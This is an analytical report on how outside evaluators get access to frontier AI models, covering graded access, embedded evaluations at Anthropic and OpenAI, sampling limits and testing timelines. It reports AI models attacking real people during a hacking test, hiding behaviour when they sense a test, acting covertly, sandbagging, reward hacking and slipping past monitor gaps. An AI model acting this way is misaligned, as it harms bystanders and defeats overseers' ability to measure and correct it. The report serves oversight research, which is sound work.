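According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications Opus 4.8 answers the hacking requests that Fable's safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers the flagged biology requests. An outside evaluator who tests Fable on virology might therefore end up measuring a different, weaker model. The public and restricted versions scored almost the same on one set of scientific research tasks (74.6% and 75.3%), but outsiders most need to measure the model in the fields where the safeguards redirect requests, and they can't do that with only a public account.

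Factors other than risk have also affected who gets access. Days after the June launch, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut off both models (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. In September it left AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. A scheme based on risk and competence would probably not have excluded one of the most experienced testers from testing a stronger model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that by late September Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. The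 following month, Britain's AI minister said that AISI would keep its early access after a White House hold, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports.

Even experienced testers need containment that matches the model, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test during an AISI hacking evaluation in July. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

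### OpenAI's default

OpenAI bases its rule on release plans. By default, it gives outside assessors information about, and access to, models "intended to be public or production-ready". When an evaluation needs more, OpenAI may provide a helpful-only model or unpublished information under strict security conditions. Charnock and colleagues include a helpful-only model even in AL1, their minimum level of access, while an evaluator working under OpenAI's rule has to make a case for one.

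OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 gives evaluators some arguments to use. It asks them to say which of three kinds of claim they want to support, because each needs a different set-up:

- To learn the most a model can do, they should use the strongest scaffolding and the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have.
- To test safeguards, they should leave the real safeguards on and attack them as hard as the expected attacker would.
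- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

The guidance also lists things that can distort a score, including cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, questions the model saw in training and deliberate underperformance. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR discounted the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tried, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound.

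This approach bases the depth of access on the question an evaluator is asking, which seems sounder than basing it on whether the company plans to sell the model. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability can point out that OpenAI itself treats refusals as a flaw in such a test, and ask for a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI still decides whether the evaluation needs that version.

### A model with a jump in biology

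Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. In the company's own tests, Heron finds the mistake in 70% of faulty laboratory procedures, compared with 35% for the previous model and 60% for trained biologists. Heron's hacking skills have hardly changed from the previous model's. The company hopes to launch Heron in three months, but will do so only if outside evaluators fail to get past its biology filters.

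Such a jump is plausible. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, which it had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Heron's biology results call for at least AL2, and AL3 is appropriate because the launch depends on the outside tests. Its hacking skills need only AL1. Charnock and colleagues let companies mix levels between, say, model access and information. Mixing them by subject goes a step further, but Anthropic's safeguards already work that way. The recipients might then get the following:

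- **Company staff** get Heron with its biology filters on, after a short internal review. Only the biology risk team can use the helpful-only version.
- **A government institute** gets AL3 for six weeks. It works on the company's servers with the helpful-only version, examines and alters the model's internal states, and reads the full biology test reports. It can use secret intelligence to aim its tests at the steps that real weapons programmes find hardest.
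- **A private biosecurity group** starts at AL2, with at least 20 working days. It can use the helpful-only version, train it on laboratory procedures and see how the filters respond. If it passes a security review and agrees to work on site, it moves up to AL3.
- **A private hacking specialist** gets AL1, with one change. An ordinary helpful-only model would also answer dangerous biology questions, so this evaluator gets a version that no longer refuses hacking requests but keeps its biology filters.
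- **Selected customers**, such as vaccine laboratories, get looser biology filters once the evaluators have reported. The hacking filters stay on, and the company keeps records of use for 30 days.
- **The public** gets Heron with all its filters, and a weaker model answers the biology requests they flag.

The hacking specialist's case shows a problem with treating AL1 as a safe minimum for every recipient. A helpful-only model is much more dangerous after the underlying model has made a jump in capability, even if the evaluator is studying something else.

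The company should also change the plan as results arrive. If the institute finds an easy way past the biology filters in its second week, customers and the public must wait. If the biosecurity group finds that the test questions were in Heron's training data, the jump may be smaller than it looked, and later evaluators might need only AL1.

### When the company sets the grade

Heron gets deep testing only because the company's own tests revealed the jump. With an easier test or poor scaffolding, the company might have seen a minor update and offered outsiders a few days with the finished product. The outsiders would probably have found little, and the company could have cited their results to support its low grade. Charnock and colleagues let the company choose the access level and give no numerical threshold for a "significant" jump.

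Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows how much judgement a grade can involve. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate enough AI research to fit two years of progress into one. It concluded that the model could not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers, which it admitted outsiders would find hard to check. An index of the company's progress, built from many test scores, had started to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Anthropic attributed the increase to human research. It also chose to keep the model off general sale, although its risk policy did not require this.

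The best reply is to give outside evaluators AL1 access to every new frontier model, whatever grade the company assigns. The grade would only decide whether they start above AL1. With a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and 20 working days, evaluators can test the grade itself. A biosecurity group that gave Heron its own set of faulty procedures would have had a good chance of spotting the jump, even if the company's test had missed it. A surprising result could then entitle evaluators to the next level, much as a worrying first result at AISI leads to longer and more manual testing.

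Companies and evaluators could also agree in advance on what would automatically trigger AL2 access, such as a rise of more than a set amount in a model's score on a shared index. Anthropic says others can reproduce its index method from public benchmark scores, and an evaluator with black-box access could run many of those benchmarks on an unreleased model.

A model that hides an ability, or has a backdoor, might still pass at AL1. A company could pick a few models graded low-risk at random for AL3, as tax authorities audit some ordinary returns. Staff who set the grades would not know which models outsiders would check in depth, and the company would avoid the expense of AL3 for most minor updates.

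Companies have often not provided even AL1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside evaluators, for example, had only a few days. Even a high grade of access did not guarantee enough time. Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished piece of AI research, and it found four. Anthropic's system card says that severe time limits restricted how many experiments the model could run, so the result is a lower bound on its ability.

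## The case for giving evaluators what employees have

Under a graded scheme, evaluators have to persuade the company to give them anything beyond the standard package. Supporters of near-parity would instead start evaluators with whatever the company's own testers had, and let the company withhold a tool, file or model only if it showed that the evaluators didn't need it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, has set out much of the argument for this level of access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like access", and they have since acted on the promise very differently.

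### Risks that lie outside the model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch. Apollo then argues, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, that how a company runs and supervises a model can matter as much to safety as the model itself. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses a model, and how staff respond when a model does something worrying.

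Suppose a company has a monitor, a program that reads what its AI agents do and flags anything suspicious. Outside testers stage 100 acts of sabotage, and the monitor catches 95. But staff run 30% of their agents through older software that isn't connected to the monitor. If sabotage is equally likely across all agents, the monitor would catch only 0.7 × 0.95 of it, or about two-thirds. The testers could stage another thousand acts without discovering this gap. To find it, they would need to see where the company runs its agents, or hear about the old software from an engineer who uses it.

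In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR also had to rely on the company to ask the five staff who gave worrying survey answers what they meant, and to look up how it had trained the model's chain of thought. An evaluator with an employee's access could have done both directly.

In both cases METR at least knew what to ask. Outsiders who receive a fixed set of documents may not know that a more important one exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes much the same case as Apollo. It describes embedded evaluators who observe models as they are trained, follow the company's decisions about building and using them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expects them to find blind spots as well as check whether it keeps its commitments.

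Apollo also points to evaluation awareness, a problem that better-written tests only partly solve. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company help because the model was doing a real job and had less reason to think it was being tested. Outsiders can't get those records through an ordinary login.

### Four claims that are hard to check from outside

Apollo has worked out what this would mean for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on one form of it, attempts by a model to subvert the measures that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo thinks developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to go on building frontier AI safely:

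- Training did not reward the model for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, the company would detect it.

Outsiders with a good interface to the model can partly check the claim about tests, but the claim about training is harder to check. Suppose a company rewards a model for fixing faulty programs, and the model learns to get the same reward by switching off the checking software. The training records would show this, but the finished model might give no sign of it, especially if it had also learned to behave well in situations that resembled tests.

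The claim about internal use is even harder to check, because it is a claim that something never happened. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and find no attempt at subversion. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains an attempt. If the company runs a million sessions a week, nearly 1,000 of them could still contain one. If the company picked the 3,000 sessions, the evaluators can't be confident of even that. They would do far better by searching all the records with their own software, as a company's risk staff might.

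Evaluators don't strictly need the same access as employees for any of this. A company could work out which records each claim depends on and supply only those. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly supports that approach, since it proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. But someone would have to decide in advance which records will matter. Evaluators who came to measure how often the monitor catches sabotage would have had no obvious reason to request a list of old software. With an employee's access, they could look at the list once it became relevant, whereas under a fixed scope they would have to stop and ask for it.

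"Employee" is also a loose standard, because access varies within a company. Accounting staff may never see an unreleased model, and a careful company keeps its helpful-only models away from most of its researchers. Equal access is therefore useful only if evaluators are compared with the staff who do the same work, generally the company's own risk team.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They use the company's internal tools and can see roughly what its own risk staff see.

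Under the September pledge, embedded evaluators were to check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic says the purpose is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Part of its reasoning is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the sensitive material and give the public their conclusions, though it can still require some redactions.

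METR published a first assessment, which it calls "high-access", on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. It covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which nobody could find out by sending questions to a model. METR could examine more than it could earlier in the year, when it had only Anthropic's staff survey to go on for much of a closely related question.

Anthropic also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, although Anthropic acknowledged in September that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators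 should see or how they should report it.

Working conditions also affect how closely an evaluator's position resembles an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that evaluators and the two companies had discussed having company staff observe embedded teams as they worked, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. An observer would make a difference even if the evaluators could open every file, because an engineer might be less willing to admit that a safeguard doesn't work. METR has since agreed to assess models at OpenAI too, so the companies evidently did not bar a whole organisation from working with both.

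### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each evaluation. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. The rules for the pilots also provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, a process for settling disputes, and cooling-off periods to deal with conflicts of interest.

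Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and examine all four of the company's claims about subversion. OpenAI said that in the first of two stages it would provide selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour its monitors had flagged. Apollo would also get tools and computing power for its own tests, and could talk to researchers who could explain the material.

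Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Transluce's pilot is shorter and focuses on one kind of evidence. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly). They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, run some of their own tools and tests on them, and read raw chains of thought. OpenAI also lets them see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which it argues that its models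 are safe.

OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices and temporary workspace, and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI first and can then take it to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

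METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. METR can query relevant checkpoints and read both the records of the model's attempts in training and testing and the monitors' reports. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and chooses its next experiments, which gives it much more freedom than a fixed list of tests would. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which METR has already helped stress-test.

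Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, aiming to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. They will publish some of what they learn, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it is a different job from telling the public whether OpenAI has fixed them.

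### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

The table sets Sam Altman's September pledge, which covered OpenAI's internal systems, beside what each evaluator has received.

| | Who goes in | What they can use | Compared with an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman's pledge** | Independent evaluators | Internal company systems | "Employee-like" |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | Internal tools, on company equipment | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams |
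| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people, for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff contacts; no Slack |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests | "Not comparable", according to Transluce |
| **METR at OpenAI** | METR staff | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Confined to that run in the first phase; no Slack |
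| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Interpretability researchers | Internals of OpenAI's models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; no Slack |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can use Slack, the system OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Von Arx also said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. An evaluator who could read staff messages might learn things that formal documents often leave out, such as that a monitor had been down all weekend or that someone had raised a concern and got no answer.

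The rule about approved contacts has a similar effect. An evaluator who already knows whom to interview can ask OpenAI for permission, but it is harder for an engineer to tip off the evaluators about a problem, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before the engineer and the evaluators could discuss anything of substance.

By early December Apollo was complaining too, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said it might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

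If Meinke's description is right, the pilot can't settle most of what Apollo set out to examine. Evaluators who see part of one model's training might make the important discovery that this part rewarded subversion. If they find nothing, the model could still have learned subversion in another part, and they would know very little about how it behaves in internal use. Apollo complained less than three weeks after announcing the four-month project, so OpenAI still has time to widen the access.

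OpenAI disputes that the access it gives evaluators is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that it chose them because they matter most for judging safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to help establish industry best practices. OpenAI also said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

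Although there was no industry standard, Altman's pledge contained its own benchmark, the access employees have, and OpenAI knew what its employees could see. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, and within about a month of its pledge, an outside team was working with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Outsiders can't easily judge how close that access comes to parity, because Anthropic supplied most of the description.

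OpenAI presented the four pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged in September to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pilots plausibly satisfy that pledge, and Mowshowitz accepts that they do. But he noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and he reads the omission as an apparent retreat from it. He also credits OpenAI for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

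On the evidence so far, OpenAI has not kept the pledge. The evaluators' accounts are the most persuasive evidence, because Apollo and Transluce want to be invited back and have little to gain from understating what they received. The pilots are still a real improvement on a few days with a finished model. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment using broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details.

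### What an employee's access still leaves out

Employees don't decide when a model is released, and neither would evaluators with the same access. Amodei's pledge lets them verify, report and help assess, but gives them no veto. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. There is a good reason for this, since a company that could blame its evaluators for approving a dangerous model might take less care itself. But without a veto, six people could find a serious flaw, explain it clearly to the company's leaders, and still see the model released.

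Apollo warns of this problem in its principles, saying that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The chance that outside testing improves a decision, p, is the chance that evaluators find a problem multiplied by the chance that the company acts on it. Suppose ordinary access gives evaluators a 10% chance of finding a serious problem, and parity raises this to 40%. If the company acts on only a quarter of what they find, parity raises p from 2.5% to 10%. The company could reach the same 10% with ordinary access if it acted on every finding. If it gave evaluators parity and also acted on every finding, p would be 40%.

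Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last objection also weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, since Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose, whereas a bank can't send government examiners away for asking questions it dislikes. Breaking such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but perhaps less if METR's findings threatened an important launch.

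Gyges goes further and suggests that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The arrangement's short history offers little support for that. Anthropic let METR examine how fast AI was accelerating its research, and the resulting report prompted calls for new regulation. A company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would probably have chosen a safer subject. Still, a company that welcomes scrutiny now may not continue to do so.

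The complaint about staffing is more practical. Six people can't read everything that a frontier developer's employees and AI agents produce, however much access they have, so they have to choose where to look. They might need automated tools just to search the records, and a lot of computing power to repeat the experiments that look most suspicious.

Evaluators also need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said at a conference in October. An expert in deceptive behaviour, for example, may not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Solaiman also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that other researchers may need the model's weights, which access to the developer's office doesn't provide, to reproduce a test.

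Companies can fix some of these shortcomings by paying for computing or inviting more specialists, but they can't easily give evaluators authority that they have no power to take away. That authority would probably have to come from governments. Anthropic has said it aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

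## How much deeper and longer access changes what evaluators find

The three camps disagree first about what evaluators would gain from more access. If a few days of prompting a model revealed as much as weeks of studying its internals, deeper access wouldn't be worth its risks. The evidence so far suggests that short black-box tests are good at finding obvious problems but can't reliably rule out hidden ones. It is less clear which kind of deeper access helps most.

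### What a clean result can rule out

The rule of thumb mentioned earlier, three divided by the sample size, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model sabotages its work in a share r of all runs. Each run then has a 1 − r chance of looking clean, and n independent runs have a (1 − r)^n chance of all looking clean. An evaluator who sees n clean runs can rule out, at 95% confidence, any r that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Solving

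(1 − r)^n = 0.05

gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1%.

A model that misbehaved in 0.5% of runs would have a 22% chance of showing no misbehavior in 300 runs. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, evaluators need 30,000 clean runs. They could finish those quickly with short questions, but hour-long tasks, run fifty at a time, would take 25 days, which is longer than most outside evaluators have had. Google DeepMind and xAI also capped how much outside evaluators could use their models, they told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

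The formula also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive later. No number of test runs would reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness breaks the same assumption, and more runs may not fix the problem. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test runs as tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at rate r in the rest. The evaluator then sees misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a) × r, so 300 clean runs show that this rate is below 1%. If the model recognises half the runs, r could be as high as 2%. If it recognises 90% of them, r could be as high as 10%, and if it recognises them all, the clean runs put no limit on r.

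To measure how awareness of being tested affects OpenAI's o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning it wrote before acting. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing speculation about being tested raised the share of runs with covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such speculation lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates presumably differ because o3's original reasoning included such speculation in the first set of runs but not in the second.

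An evaluator who saw only that first set would have underestimated o3's covert behaviour by nearly half. But o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of runs after the researchers put the idea of a test into its reasoning, so awareness of testing reduced the misbehaviour but didn't stop it. For a model like this, the true rate might be about twice what a test shows, which is a serious error but much less serious than a test revealing nothing. The experiment required more than ordinary black-box access, which doesn't let evaluators rewrite a model's reasoning partway through.

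Models don't always write it down when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview with an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes a model's internal states briefly in plain language. It applied the tool to simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, after discarding those that openly mentioned testing. Of the model's turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no sign of it.

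*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, breaks down that last figure. Awareness appeared only internally in 6.5% of turns, only in the model's text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone reading everything the model wrote would therefore have noticed awareness in 1.1% of turns, while the internal tool found it in 6.8%. But the tool missed most of the cases in which the model openly mentioned a test.

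In one conversation, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, and in its reasoning it discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation. Nothing in the text suggested it doubted the request was real, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its internal states included "safety evaluation context".

Anthropic also checked whether the tool flags signs of test awareness when there is no test. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, it flagged seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic warned that false alarms might be more common in real work with higher stakes.

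An average awareness rate of 6.8% hardly affects the sampling limit. If the model recognised 6.8% of test runs and behaved perfectly in them, 300 clean runs would still rule out misbehaviour rates above about 1.1%. But awareness was concentrated in certain scenarios, including those in which the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, and these are the tests where evaluators most need honest behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others, which is mildly reassuring.

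To see whether awareness of being tested was changing behaviour, Anthropic used steering, which means pushing a model's internal states in a chosen direction while it runs. Researchers recorded those states on pairs of similar prompts, where an AI agent recognises a test in one but not in the other. They subtracted one set of states from the other to get a direction for "this is a test", then pushed an early version of Mythos Preview away from it. They did the same with two related directions, and with random ones as a control.

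Steering moderately increased Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. These results are fairly good, but Anthropic could steer the model only weakly, because stronger steering made its output degenerate.

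Other studies also differ on how much awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour varied by model. It also describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during tests but not in normal use. Steering the model towards believing it was in normal use reduced its use of type hints. Researchers already knew how the model behaved outside tests, so the experiment is good evidence that steering can recover ordinary behaviour.

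The internal measurements also have weaknesses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Devbunova's warning that probes, which search a model's internal states for a known pattern, may be reacting to the format of a prompt. Anthropic's probe was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with those from Anthropic's verbaliser.

Later models still show awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced this awareness in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 show it at significant rates and don't always put it into words. The paper suggests that evaluators could address this without access to internals by comparing a model's behaviour in test-like and realistic settings, and claiming only what the comparison supports. But the realistic settings would have to fool the model, and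 evaluators couldn't be sure they had without looking inside it.

### Whether white-box tools find more

The argument for deeper access is older than most of this evidence. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, outside auditors of the leading closed models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send inputs and read outputs. The paper warned about the limits of sampling, and also that a developer who knew the tests could correct a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

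Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with white-box access could calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to a prompt would push a model towards a harmful answer. Their paper mostly described what auditors would be able to do, and had little evidence of what they would find in a leading closed model.

Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued for black-box testing. It called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and examined when auditors need more. It argued that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk, and are certain to produce results that match how the system behaves in practice. The o3 experiment is a counterexample to the last claim, because o3 behaved differently when it wrote that it might be in a test.

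Researchers have since started to measure what deeper access adds. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that alter a model's weights or internal states with attacks that use only prompts. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks the researchers had held back. Tampering may therefore give evaluators some warning of weaknesses to prompts that nobody has tried yet, even if the public will never have access to the weights.

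*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. To confuse the second team, the first also added harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives.

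In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception inside the model. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the quirks caused false alarms. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

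The team failed to reliably detect sandbagging, but the results support letting evaluators train models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Detection was difficult because the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is can use the higher score regardless. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may have been easier to restore in their models than in one that had learned to sandbag on its own.

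The most systematic comparison is less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool, and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

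| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

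The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations.

One reason may be that the investigator used the tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use a tool, or couldn't tell useful signals from noise even when the tool had produced good evidence. Human specialists might do better. The best-performing black-box tools also need more access than a customer's chat window provides, since the evaluator has to be able to write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that evaluators will find more just because they can see a model's internals. They also need methods that work, and time to learn to use them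 on an unfamiliar model.

The benefits of access to a company are clearer than those of access to a model's internals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

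### How long evaluators have had

The table below gives testing times that companies or evaluators have made public. Most come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
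|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unnamed groups | Between three and five weeks |
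| Grok 4 | 2025 | Unnamed groups | More than five weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, beginning four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
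| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's work on GPT-5 is the longest test for which a named evaluator has published dates. Google DeepMind and xAI reported longer tests but didn't say who ran them, so outsiders can't ask the evaluators how they used the time. The European Union's guideline is at least 20 working days, which few of the tests in the table could have met. The disclosed testing times don't appear to be getting longer, but they may not be typical of those that weren't disclosed.

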